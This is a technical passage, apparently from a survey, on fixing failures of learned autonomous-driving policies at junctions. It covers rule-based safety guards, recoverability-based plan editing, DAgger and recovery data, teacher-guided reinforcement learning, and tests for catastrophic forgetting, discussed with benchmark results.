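A rule applies wherever its condition holds, so it can cover junctions that nobody has reported yet. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added five rules to TFv6, a research model, in the CARLA simulator. The rules deal with obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed. They check each command just before it reaches the car. They leave the network unchanged, as did the speed layer that stopped the spins in AlpaSim.

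The red-light rule first works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop before the line, then compares it with the car's actual speed:

v_stop = √(2ad)
limit = (v_stop − v) / v_comfort

Here a is the assumed braking rate, d is the distance to the stop line minus a safety buffer, v is the car's speed, and v_comfort is a constant that scales the result. The rule clips the limit to between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). With 20 metres left and braking at 3 metres per second squared, v_stop is about 11 metres per second, or 39 km/h. If the car is going 50 km/h and v_comfort is 5 metres per second, the limit is about −0.6, so the car must brake at 60% or more of full braking.

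When the car is stopped at the line, d and v are both zero, so the limit is also zero and the car may not accelerate. In principle, the same rule therefore covers both running a red light and pulling away on red. However, the rule weights the limit by the network's confidence that the light is red, so it can't help when the network misclassifies the light.

The guard replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that satisfies all five rules. Four of the rules only cap acceleration or require braking, so in practice the strictest one applies. On Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations, the guard raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, with no change in the overall driving score.

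The rules would leave many of the turn failures in *LaWanle* unfixed. The steering rule acts only when the car is about to lose control, so it would not correct a car that runs wide at low speed. No rule chooses a lane or makes the car take a turn it has missed. The obstacle rule ignores anything outside a corridor around the planned path, so during a left turn across traffic, an oncoming car that will cross that path in two seconds may not count as a threat until it is very close.

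### Guards that can also get the car moving again

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) divides a guard into three parts: a monitor that estimates how safe a command is, a fallback such as braking, and a scheme for switching or blending between the policy and the fallback. One monitor measures how much room the car would have left if it started braking now. The paper also warns that the monitor can be wrong about safety outside the conditions it was designed for.

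Even a good monitor needs a fallback that is safer than the original plan. Cruise's crash shows why such a fallback is hard to provide at a junction. The car braked hard because of a safety feature, the "reflexive planner", meant to avoid a severe frontal collision. Braking may have been the smaller risk given the evidence the planner had, as Cruise argued, but it left the car stopped in the path of the other vehicle.

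*AutoAgent0* (2026) measured what each part of a guard contributes by adding the parts one after another to SparseDriveV2, a learned policy, and testing each version on Fail2Drive.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
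| The full system with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule checks prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes. The car had only a cautious fallback when the checker rejected every plan. Other braking guards had the same problem. In a separate comparison with one run on each of 160 routes, a rule that braked whenever the car came too close to another vehicle lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%.

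The full system therefore includes a library of manoeuvres such as creeping forward, going around an obstacle and reversing. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks one, and the rule checker either accepts it or returns the reason for rejecting it so that the model can try again. More routes succeeded, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route because the car was moving instead of waiting. The model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and at 36 km/h a car travels ten metres every second. This kind of recovery therefore suits a stalled car but is too slow for one halfway through a bad turn.

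The rules account for only part of these results. The better detection came partly from modules trained to find pedestrians and static obstacles, and perfect scene information improved the results further. Much of the apparent problem with rules comes from flaws in the scene information they rely on.

### Recoverability policy editing

A guard should step in early enough to help, but not so often that it spoils good driving. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use two trained estimates to decide when to step in. They freeze the original policy and add a small network that corrects its plan. This takes longer than writing a rule because both the estimates and the network have to be trained.

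The first estimate, F, predicts whether the original policy will stay safe if it keeps driving from the current situation. Guan and Li collected examples by letting the policy drive in simulation. If it finished without colliding or leaving the drivable area, they gave every moment of the drive a label of 1. If it failed, they gave every moment up to the failure a label of 0. F is trained to predict these labels from the policy's internal features.

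The second estimate, G, judges whether a corrected plan can bring the car back to a situation that the original policy can handle, and how quickly. In theory, if the car returns safely after τ steps, then

G = β^τ

and if it doesn't return, G is 0. The constant β is slightly less than 1, so a quick return scores higher than a slow one. With the value of 0.99 that Guan and Li use in training, returning in 20 steps gives about 0.82 and returning in 100 gives about 0.37.

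The two estimates control a gate. It opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes once F rises above 0.9. The wide gap between the two thresholds for F keeps the gate from opening and closing every moment. The plan that the car follows is

new plan = original plan + g × correction

where g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. The correction moves the planned positions at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds forwards, backwards or sideways. It fades to nothing before the three-second mark. Reinforcement learning trains the correction to make G as large as possible.

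If F is low and G is below 0.1, a closed gate stays closed. The original policy then continues towards a failure that the method treats as unrecoverable. A real car would need another fallback for this case, such as emergency braking, which can make a crash less severe even when it can't prevent it.

Guan and Li illustrate the method with a recorded scene in which the car approaches a red light and another vehicle enters its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car slows down for the light. The other vehicle stops to let it pass, then sets off again, and the two collide. With the edited policy, the gate opens three times for a total of 2.1 seconds. The corrections move the plan to the left and speed up the car, so it passes the other vehicle with 53 centimetres to spare. Without either of the first two corrections, the car crashes.

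The scene shows that braking isn't always the right response. But the car accelerates toward a red light, and Guan and Li don't report whether it crossed the line on red. Their training labels count collisions and departures from the drivable area but not signal violations, so a policy that ran red lights on empty roads could receive a high F, and the gate would stay closed. The other vehicle repeats its recorded motion, so it couldn't react to the faster car.

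Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios that included unusual and hazardous situations. They compared it with a version of the policy that they had retrained by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios.

| | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still unsafe, of 244 originally unsafe scenarios | 244 | 127 | 133 |
| Newly unsafe, of 1,464 originally safe scenarios | 0 | 13 | 593 |
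| Total unsafe | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The edited policy repaired 117 scenarios, the 48% reduction in failures that Guan and Li report. The 13 new failures bring the net reduction down to 43%. That is still a good result, and far better than the retrained policy's. But the retrained policy learned only from scenarios in which the original had failed, so its losses may be due more to narrow training data than to retraining in general.

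The gate never opened in about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, so the car drove exactly as before. One possible reason is that F depends on the original policy's internal features. If the policy fails to detect a vehicle, F may fail to detect it too.

Guan and Li also prove that their method keeps the car safe after any disturbance from which it can recover. The proof assumes that F and G are exact and that the next situation follows predictably from the car's action. In the experiments, F and G are neural networks that make mistakes, as the 13 new failures suggest. The proof is therefore a reason for the design, but it doesn't guarantee that a car using it will be safe.

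### Do rules drive better?

Results on the closed-loop benchmark NavSafe-∞ support checking and correcting a learned policy, but not replacing it with hand-written rules, although some engineers cite such benchmarks as a reason to do so. According to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), NavSafe-∞ contains 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories, all derived from real driving logs. In tests for *AutoAgent0*, the best of eight learned policies succeeded in 50.7% of the scenarios. The guard raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, but made the ride less comfortable. The comparison included no planner that works by rules alone, so it doesn't show whether one would do better.

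Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested planning more fairly by keeping the perception of UniAD, one of the models in *LaWanle*, and replacing its learned planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones on HUGSIM. Nine scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven lower. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It was especially good at avoiding standing cars, which it hit in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner.

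However, the best hand-written planner left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's predicted road layout often lacked the branch the car was supposed to take. It also did no better against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD did not predict their movements. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which could inflate the score of a planner that swerves around obstacles. WA-JEPA, a learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

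The test behind older evidence for rules has a similar problem. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a simple rule-based planner achieved the best closed-loop results on nuPlan, but the simulated traffic followed similar rules, which may have given it an unfair advantage. In *DriveZero* (2026), a learned planner scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, ahead of 89.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. The learned planner received exact information about the scene instead of camera images, so its score doesn't measure perception. NAVSIM also hardly penalises missed turns, so the score is also weak evidence about performance at junctions.

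Simple physical rules can work in cases their writers did not foresee. One part of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' obstacle rule, for example, brakes for any solid object that the radar detects on the planned path, even if the network has never learned what the object is. Critics argue more generally that rules cover only foreseen cases, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) gives them some support. It finds that PDM-Closed does well on standard benchmarks but that its fixed structure holds it back in rare situations.

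The claim that rule sets keep growing is plausible but harder to test, because companies don't publish them. Five rules reduced collisions on Fail2Drive, but they don't cover lane choice, missed turns or stalling. Each of these would need its own rules, with exceptions for blocked lanes, roadworks and police officers directing traffic.

The most serious objection to using rules at junctions is that they can conflict. Rules that only slow the car are easy to combine, because the car can always follow the strictest one. Once a rule also requires the car to clear the junction, someone has to decide which rule takes priority when a vehicle approaches from the side. A learned policy faces the same conflict, but its priorities come from training, so engineers may find them harder to see and change.

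## Retraining the policy on the failed manoeuvre

A guard does not change the learned policy, so the car keeps planning the same bad turn and relies on the guard to catch it. To change the plan itself, engineers have to retrain the policy, and their main decision is which examples to use.

| Training data | Who brings the car into the situation | Who supplies the right action |
|---|---|---|
| More human driving | A human driver | The same driver |
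| DAgger | The policy | A teacher |
| Recovery data | The engineer, who pushes the car off its line | A teacher or the recorded driver |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy | Nobody, since a reward scores the outcome |
| Driver takeovers | The policy, until the driver steps in | The driver, from then on |

The middle column matters because of compounding error: a policy needs practice in the situations that its own mistakes produce.

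### More examples of good turns

The easiest option is to search the fleet's logs for good human turns at similar junctions and add them to the training set. This helps most when the policy has hardly learned the manoeuvre. *LaWanle* describes an extreme case, in which Gao and colleagues started from the driving model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane but isn't designed to turn at junctions. As shipped, the model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. After training on recorded human drives, some shown from slightly shifted viewpoints, it passed 51%.

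Further recordings help much less when a policy has already learned from a great many. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on 20,000 hours of human driving from 25 countries. In the AlpaSim simulator, the model drove an average of 0.44 km between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. More training on real recordings left this distance roughly unchanged at 0.42 km. Training on human drives re-rendered by the simulator raised it to 0.50 km, so part of the problem was that the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model.

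Imitation can even make a model worse. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) gave two published camera-based models the same extra training on re-rendered human drives. VaVAM's AlpaSim score rose from 3.9 to 25.2 out of 100, while LTFv6's fell from 26.5 to 12.8. On recorded scenes, both models' plans moved closer to the human path, so checking only the open-loop error would have missed LTFv6's decline.

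### The DAgger loop and its error bound

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing situations by letting the policy drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this loop:

1. The teacher drives, and the engineer trains a first policy to imitate those drives.
2. The current policy drives and reaches situations of its own making.
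3. The teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds the labelled situations to everything collected so far.
5. The engineer trains a new policy on the whole set.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for N rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the teacher can make some of the decisions in step 2. Otherwise a weak first policy may spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

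For plain imitation, the upper limit on the added cost was T²ε, where T is the number of decisions in a drive and ε the error rate on the expert's path. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove a limit that grows only in proportion to T:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here π̂ is one of the policies that the loop produces and π* is the teacher. The error rate ε_N is the lowest that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations visited over all N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The last term doesn't grow with T.

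In the earlier example of a five-second turn with 50 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, plain imitation can add up to 2.5 failed steps. If the teacher can always recover from an error with at most three failed steps, DAgger's limit is 3 × 50 × 0.001, or 0.15, plus the constant. Using the same error rate for both methods slightly favours DAgger, because ε_N includes errors in situations caused by the policy's own mistakes, where errors are probably more common than on the expert's path.

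The proof also assumes unlimited driving in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. The proof is a good reason to try the method on a driving model, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

The factor u depends on the manoeuvre. If a car runs half a metre wide, a competent teacher can steer it back within a second or so, so u is small. If it pulls out in front of an oncoming car, the teacher may be unable to prevent the crash. One wrong action can then ruin the rest of the drive, so u approaches T and the limit is quadratic again. DAgger should therefore help more with cars that run wide than with cars that turn across traffic too soon.

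The practical difficulty is finding a teacher to supply the correct steering. A person would have to label thousands of moments from drives in which the software had made mistakes. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues consider repeated expert labelling impractical in driving because interventions are expensive, unsafe or infeasible. Most experiments use a program as the teacher.

### From 19% to 76% of turns

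The teacher in *LaWanle* is a program that can read the simulator's map. When the car leaves the line the human driver kept in the lane, the teacher computes a path back to it. According to *Lao Siji*, the path has to rejoin that line within two to three seconds without too sharp a swerve. If the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, the teacher gives no label. The teacher corrects only the path. The policy and a rule-based speed layer set the speed, and the speed layer slows the car for bends and vehicles ahead.

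Gao and colleagues froze the network's vision encoder, which interprets the camera images, and trained 5% of the parameters. They collected data in five rounds, one in nuPlan scenes and four in 719 AlpaSim scenes that they kept out of all tests. Collecting the data took about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and the final training took about one hour.

The pass rate on AlpaSim turns rose from 51% to 76%. Over both stages, it rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, neither of which the group used for training. When the group left out the examples that the teacher had labelled in the policy's own drives, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points on each of the three simulators, so these examples account for only part of the 25-point gain on AlpaSim. The final training also ran for almost twice as many steps as the offline stage and included unlabelled situations in which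 the policy learned only to keep clear of road edges and other vehicles.

The speed layer, a set of hand-written rules added at the same stage, was another possible explanation. Removing it lowered the overall AlpaSim score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 but didn't clearly change the share of turns passed. Anyone looking only at the overall score would have credited retraining with an improvement that came from these rules.

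The gain on Odyssey needs more caution, because most of it came from the policy reaching more junctions. On the turns that the policy reached both before and after DAgger, its pass rate rose by only 2 points, with a 95% interval from −8 to +13. The driving logs used to train the policy also overlap with 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes. The policy had no measurable advantage over other models on those scenes, though the comparison could only have detected a large one.

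### Recovery data that repaired only its own errors

After DAgger, the policy still failed a quarter of the turns on AlpaSim and about half elsewhere. The diagnosis suggested that the policy undercorrects small heading errors inside the junction, so it made sense to train it to correct them. DAgger collects such errors only when the policy makes them, whereas recovery data include errors introduced deliberately.

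Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line on the approach to junctions and inside them, and had the map teacher label the way back. This produced 9,091 examples. They then trained the finished policy for another 12,000 steps, drawing a quarter of each batch from the new examples. They also trained a control policy from the same starting point for the same number of steps, without new data.

The policy learned from the examples to handle turns in which the group pushed the car. It completed 23 of 27 such turns on AlpaSim without incident, against 14 for the control. On turns without a push, it was no better than the control on any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower (interval 6 to 27).

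To find out what the policy had learned instead, the group shifted its route input 1.75 metres to the side. The retrained policy's plan moved by 38% of the shift, or about 67 centimetres, compared with 17% for the control. In the recovery examples, the route had always run along the lane that the label led back to, so the policy could return to the lane by steering towards the route, with less need for visual information about the road.

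That shortcut works on AlpaSim but not with Odyssey's coarse route. The group retested the policy on 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before the recovery training. It now drove 2 of them cleanly, or 11 when the group supplied a route that followed the lane. This explains the trouble on Odyssey fairly well, but it may not explain the loss on HUGSIM.

The group fixed this by making the route unreliable during training. In two of every three drives, they shifted it by up to 3 metres and added jitter, while the label still led to the true lane, so the policy had to rely more on the camera images. After this training, its plan followed a shifted route no more than the control's did, and it still completed 21 of the 27 turns with a push.

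No version of this remedy with a displaced route was clearly better at turns, on any simulator, than a control trained for equally long without new data. The group trained two versions, each from three separately trained policies. On Odyssey they passed 8 and 9 points more turns than the policies they started from, with both intervals just above zero, but they had also trained for 12,000 more steps. The control gained 5 points from those 12,000 steps, and it passed 9 points more than a control that had stopped after 6,000.

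The remedy may still have helped, because the equally long control exists for only one of the three starting policies. For that policy, one version's advantage disappears and the other's shrinks from 9 points to 5, with an interval from −4 to +15. But the group tried 37 variants, mostly on small sets of turns, and with that many we'd expect about one to look clearly better by luck.

A manufacturer can easily make the same mistake, because the version retrained on the failed junction has nearly always had more training than the version it replaces. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether the new examples helped. To find out, the manufacturer would need to train a third version for as long as the retrained one, but without the new examples.

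### Which ingredients matter

*Lao Siji* reports many more experiments on this policy. They come from the same group as *LaWanle*, so they don't confirm its results independently, but they measure the effect of each part of the method separately. The table shows how the average score over the 433 AlpaSim scenes changed. With three training runs per version, differences below 0.02 could be noise.

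| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add five rounds of the policy's own driving | +0.142 |
| Leave out the situations that the teacher labelled | −0.117 |
| Leave out recorded scenes shown from shifted positions | −0.063 |
| Leave out the policy's unlabelled situations | −0.008 |
| Drop the speed limit based on the vehicle ahead | −0.150 |

Most of the gain from the policy's own driving came in the first two rounds. The last three together added 0.027, and the fifth added nothing measurable.

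The unlabelled situations show no benefit in the table because the teacher's labels already provided the same benefit. In an earlier version without a teacher, they raised the score by 0.111. Most of that gain disappeared when Gao and colleagues removed the penalty for coming too close to road edges and vehicles. Letting a policy reach its own mistakes helps only if the training also includes a signal, such as a label or a penalty, that identifies what was wrong.

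The scenes shown from shifted positions are also a simple kind of recovery data, and unlike the junction pushes, they helped. They move the camera up to a metre sideways or turn it by a few degrees, and the label is the human driver's path. Timing doesn't explain the difference, because in *LaWanle* the pushes did no good even when the group included them from the start of training. Coverage might explain it, since the shifted scenes surround about 70,000 recorded moments of all kinds of driving, while the pushes provided 9,091 examples around junctions. Gao and colleagues suggest coverage as a possible reason why the shifted scenes help, but they haven't tested it.

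More human driving data again did not help. Imitating the human drives from the simulator's training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Imitating for longer before DAgger gave the smallest open-loop error among comparable versions but also the largest increase in at-fault failures.

None of these training changes reduced at-fault frontal collisions, which stayed between 12 and 18 in every version. Removing the rule about the vehicle ahead raised the number from 15 to 76. Since the teacher's labels never slowed the car, these experiments can't show whether DAgger could teach a car to wait. A teacher would have to label the speed as well as the path to repair a left turn in front of oncoming traffic.

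### Guided drives and learned teachers

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues use the human recording as a loose guide, which removes the need for a teacher. While the policy drives, it proposes 64 plans at each step, and the simulator carries out the one closest to what the human driver did. If that plan is more than 3 metres from the human path on average, the simulator blends it into the human path over the next three seconds. The finished drive then serves as a new demonstration, so the policy learns from its own driving, kept close to the human's.

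Training on three such drives in each of 8,251 scenes raised the model's distance between incidents from 0.44 to 0.63 km on 920 new scenes. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 5.3% to 2.4%. Removing either kind of guidance lost most of the gain in distance, which was 0.48 km without the choice among 64 plans and 0.50 km without the blending. With both, a second round of collection and training raised the distance to 0.66 km, but the collision rate went back up to 4.2%.

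Although it was not tested on a road, the policy also kept its advantage in scenes reconstructed with a different rendering method, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of one renderer.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the human's drive is still a good example once the car has deviated from it. If the car reaches a junction two seconds late, the recorded driver's path may lead through a gap in traffic that has since closed. The method is also unsuited to a car that goes straight on where it should turn, unless some of its 64 plans include the turn or the blending forces the car to turn.

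Da Col and colleagues train the teacher itself, using reinforcement learning. Their teacher receives the exact positions of all vehicles and a map instead of images, so its simulator has nothing to render and runs very fast. At each step its reward is

reward = progress in lane + bonus for reaching the goal − penalty for collision − penalty for leaving the road

The camera-based student model then drives in AlpaSim. The software copies each situation the student reaches into the teacher's simulator, the teacher drives on from there, and the teacher's path becomes the student's training label. This is the DAgger loop, except that it keeps only the 512 most recent drives instead of all of them.

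After two passes through 1,669 scenes, LTFv6's score on 441 new scenes had risen from 26.5 to 41.8 and VaVAM's from 3.9 to 37.1. A simplified version of *RoaD* reached 32.9 and 30.7 respectively. The comparison is slightly unfair to *RoaD*, which couldn't choose among 64 plans because these models produce only one at a time. On the private test set of a public competition, VaVAM rose from 6.7 to 35.8, but LTFv6 only from 25.1 to 32.2.

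A better controller helped VaVAM almost as much as a better teacher might have. VaVAM plans without knowing the car's current speed, and on fast roads its plans required impossible braking, which the controller turned into swerves. Limiting the combined braking and cornering force raised VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6 with no further training.

The teacher's own performance also limits the student's, and the teacher scores 64.8 with the same controller. But a higher-scoring teacher doesn't always train a better student. Two alternatives scored higher than the chosen teacher in a simpler test, but their students drove less far between infractions. Those teachers relied on a memory of earlier moments, which the student had no access to. A teacher that knows exact positions can cause a similar problem at a junction. It will brake for a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, even though the student's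 camera shows no reason to brake.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) addresses this problem by matching the teacher's field of view to the student's. It also briefly simulates each of the teacher's corrections before accepting it as a label, and focuses on situations the teacher can still solve. This improved SimLingo, a published driving model, in CARLA. The simulation assumes that nearby vehicles won't react, which is hardest to justify in a left turn across traffic. The method also needs CARLA to produce the situations and matching images, so it can't yet work directly on real driving data.

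Da Col and colleagues don't report results by manoeuvre. In their example, VaVAM drifts out of its lane before a junction and hits an oncoming vehicle. After retraining, it stops at the red light. The teacher's reward contains nothing about traffic lights, so this example is weak evidence that the model learned to obey them.

### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

An engineer could also apply the reward directly to the failing policy. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations of the right action, so in principle the policy could learn when to wait and when to go.

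The main obstacle to direct reinforcement learning is the amount of driving it needs. Da Col and colleagues compared it with learning from a teacher in a simulator without images, starting both from the same policy. Learning from the teacher took 6,800 drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning took 6.2 million. The teacher had needed 22 million drives, but in a simulator where they took very little computation. Training it took about a day on one consumer graphics card, plus six hours to adapt it to the new scenes, and one teacher can train many students.

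AlpaSim, which simulates camera images, took 524 seconds on eight data-centre processors to produce 32 drives of 20 seconds each. At that rate, 6.2 million drives of nine seconds would take almost a year and a half.

The one advantage of training directly on the reward was that it gave the policy an incentive to surpass the teacher, which imitation does not. Given enough driving, this policy covered 3.5 km between infractions, compared with 3.2 km for the teacher and 2.9 km for the policy that had learned from the teacher.

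The reward also has to include everything that matters at the junction, including signals, and the simulated drivers have to react to the car. Otherwise, the policy may learn timings that work only in the simulator. For a failure such as pulling away on red, writing the reward and the traffic model may well take longer than the training.

### Examples built from driver takeovers

A Level 2 fleet produces data close to DAgger's without a simulator. The policy's own driving leads to an error, and the human driver then takes over and demonstrates the recovery, with real images and real traffic. For a rare junction that nobody has reconstructed in simulation, these takeovers may be the only examples of the policy's own errors.

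*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that valid corrections from experts or interventions are hard to obtain at the scale of road driving, and that the situations a policy reaches differ in how recoverable they are and how clean a correction they offer. In the earlier example of worn turn arrows, drivers took over in 60 of 4,000 left turns. Sampling the five seconds of driving after each takeover ten times a second would give 3,000 labelled situations, compared with about 273,000 labelled by the teacher in *Lao Siji*.

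The labels also start late. If the car began to go wrong two seconds before the driver reacted, the log has no correct action for those two seconds, which matter most for training. The driver may then make an emergency stop in the middle of the junction, and a policy that imitates this learns to brake there instead of turning in earlier.

An engineer can get around this by reconstructing the scene from the log, placing the car where it was a few seconds before the takeover, and letting a teacher program label the approach. The engineer then uses the takeover to find the situation, and the driver's own action matters less. Someone still has to remove the takeovers that had nothing to do with an error. *LaWanle*, *RoaD* and *OPTED* took their corrections from simulation, so their results don't show how well a policy would learn from real takeovers.

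### Targeted data or larger models

Repairing one manoeuvre at a time may be the wrong approach. On this view, failures at worn arrows, skewed junctions and badly placed signals all occur because the model has learned a poor representation of roads, and a larger model trained on more varied data would fix the whole class of failures, including those nobody has reported. Tesla presents version 15 of FSD in much this way.

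Model size seems to help. In the tests by Da Col and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters, scored 55.2, well ahead of both retrained students, which have at most 356 million. But Qwen-Drive 1.0, which also has billions of parameters, scored only 25.4. Alpamayo 1.5 also needed almost a second per plan on a data-centre processor, which is too slow for a moving car. In *LaWanle*, the retrained lane-keeping model passed more turns than Alpamayo 1.5 on all three simulators, although the difference was large only on Odyssey (56% against 28%).

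Work on simulated traffic gives a cleaner comparison because the models belong to the same family. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) trained a 7-million-parameter model on its own guided driving, and the model outperformed a 102-million-parameter version without this training. The task was to imitate traffic realistically, so the result may not carry over to a car that relies on cameras at a junction.

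These experiments show that a policy can be trained on a great deal of human driving and still lack training in handling its own mistakes. They don't refute the case for scale, because continuing to train one model on recordings, as in *RoaD*, is a much smaller step than training a new model on many times the data.

Narrowly targeted data did no better, however. The examples that taught the lane-keeping model to turn came from whole drives through 719 varied scenes, while the examples that failed to do so came from pushes at junctions. The two sets also differed greatly in size, which may explain some of the difference in results. Still, an engineer with a failure at one junction would do well to let the policy drive through many junctions and collect whatever errors it makes, instead of staging only the reported error.

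The case for broader data is strongest when the policy misreads the scene. All three groups froze their networks' vision encoders, partly to keep them from adapting to flaws in the rendered images. Their training could therefore change how a car steers through a turn, but not how it interprets a faded arrow. If a car mistakes the arrow for a straight-on sign, engineers have to retrain the vision encoder on real images of worn arrows from many junctions.

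## Testing whether the fix works and what it breaks

Retraining the vision encoder changes the information that every later part of the network receives, so it can alter how the car drives everywhere, including at junctions with freshly painted markings. Changes to the planning layers can also affect manoeuvres other than the one they were meant to fix. Engineers therefore have to check whether the failure is gone and what else has changed, usually starting with the narrowest test and ending with the broadest.

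| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The original event | Does the new version avoid the recorded failure? |
| Variations of the event | Does it still succeed with a different start, speed, light or traffic? |
| Unseen junctions of the same kind | Did it learn the manoeuvre or only the place? |
| Other manoeuvres | What does it now do worse? |
| Silent running in the fleet | What does it plan in situations that nobody thought to test? |

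### From the original event to unseen junctions

A new version has to handle the original event correctly, but doing so proves little. If the old software failed on only 2% of its drives through the junction, it would usually pass the same test. The new version may also have memorised the scene. If engineers trained it on recordings of that junction, the network may have learned to link a particular shopfront to the right steering angle, and it would then fail at the next junction with a similarly worn arrow.

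Testing on variations of the event makes chance successes less likely, but the variations still contain the shopfront. They can also test too narrow a skill. Gao and colleagues trained a policy on recovery data. It handled most turns in which they pushed the car off its line, but it was no better at ordinary turns.

Testing a policy at junctions it hasn't seen shows whether it has learned the manoeuvre. Engineers have to set aside whole junctions for this, because customers' cars cross the same junction thousands of times and a random split of the recordings would put nearly every junction in both the training set and the test set. Engineers also have to avoid choosing remedies by their test results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they decided to make the route unreliable in training after seeing plain recovery data fail on Odyssey, so Odyssey was no longer a fully independent test of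 that remedy.

At each step, the retrained version needs to be compared with the deployed version to see whether a release would improve the cars on the road, and with a control trained for the same length of time, as in *LaWanle*, to see whether the new examples helped.

### How repairing one manoeuvre damages another

A policy doesn't keep its left turns and its lane changes in separate places. Many of the same parameters contribute to both. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on the new examples, L_new. For a small step of size η, the error on an older manoeuvre, L_old, changes by roughly

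ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

The gradients ∇L_old and ∇L_new show how the errors on the older manoeuvre and the new examples change with the model's parameters. Training on the new examples also improves the older manoeuvre if the gradients point in similar directions, but makes it worse if they point in opposing directions. Training on the new examples alone does nothing to prevent this loss of earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

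In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of forgetting in driving planners. They used two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive a list of surrounding objects instead of camera images. They updated each planner on seven groups of nuPlan scenarios, one group after another, and then tested it in simulation on 56 scenarios, eight from each group.

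The experiment compared four ways of updating the planner. The simplest retrains all parameters. The second freezes the planner and trains only adapters, which are small added layers. The third adds replay to the adapters, mixing in 512 stored examples from each earlier group. The fourth combines adapters with gradient projection, which removes from each training step the directions that matter most to earlier groups. The table shows nuPlan's closed-loop score, from 0 to 1, and how many of the 56 scenarios changed from pass to fail (lost) or from fail to pass (gained).

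| Version | PlanTF score | Lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| All parameters | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters and replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters and projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Li and colleagues repeated these runs with another random seed and with the groups in reverse order, for 24 runs in all. No run produced a final planner that drove measurably better than the one it started from. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, even the two well-protected versions of Diffusion Planner scored slightly lower than the starting planner, at 0.820 and 0.829 compared with 0.851.

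Most of the damage to the adapter version of Diffusion Planner came from training on one group of scenarios, called "stationary", which raised the average error of the planned positions in the other six groups by about 8 metres. The planner may have learned to stay still, but this is a guess, because the group names describe the scenarios only loosely. Replay and projection prevented at least 97% of the damage when this group came last in training, but none when it came first, because neither method had stored anything from the planner's original training. A manufacturer that uses replay should therefore include examples from the original training set as well as from recent fixes.

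Forgetting doesn't explain all of the losses. In the main runs, PlanTF lost much of its score in the first update, which used a kind of scenario it had already trained on. The usual measure of forgetting compares the final planner with the planner just after it learned each group, so it misses any loss that had already happened by that point, which shows up only in a comparison with the deployed version.

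Training on all seven groups at once, in random order, recovered much of the lost performance. PlanTF with all parameters retrained scored 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 instead of 0.318. Neither scored higher than its starting version. A company would probably do better, since it can keep its old data and doesn't have to make seven narrow updates in a row. The training method may also have contributed to the collapse, because Li and colleagues didn't average the parameters over recent training steps, whereas Diffusion Planner's developers had.

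### Forgetting in camera-based models

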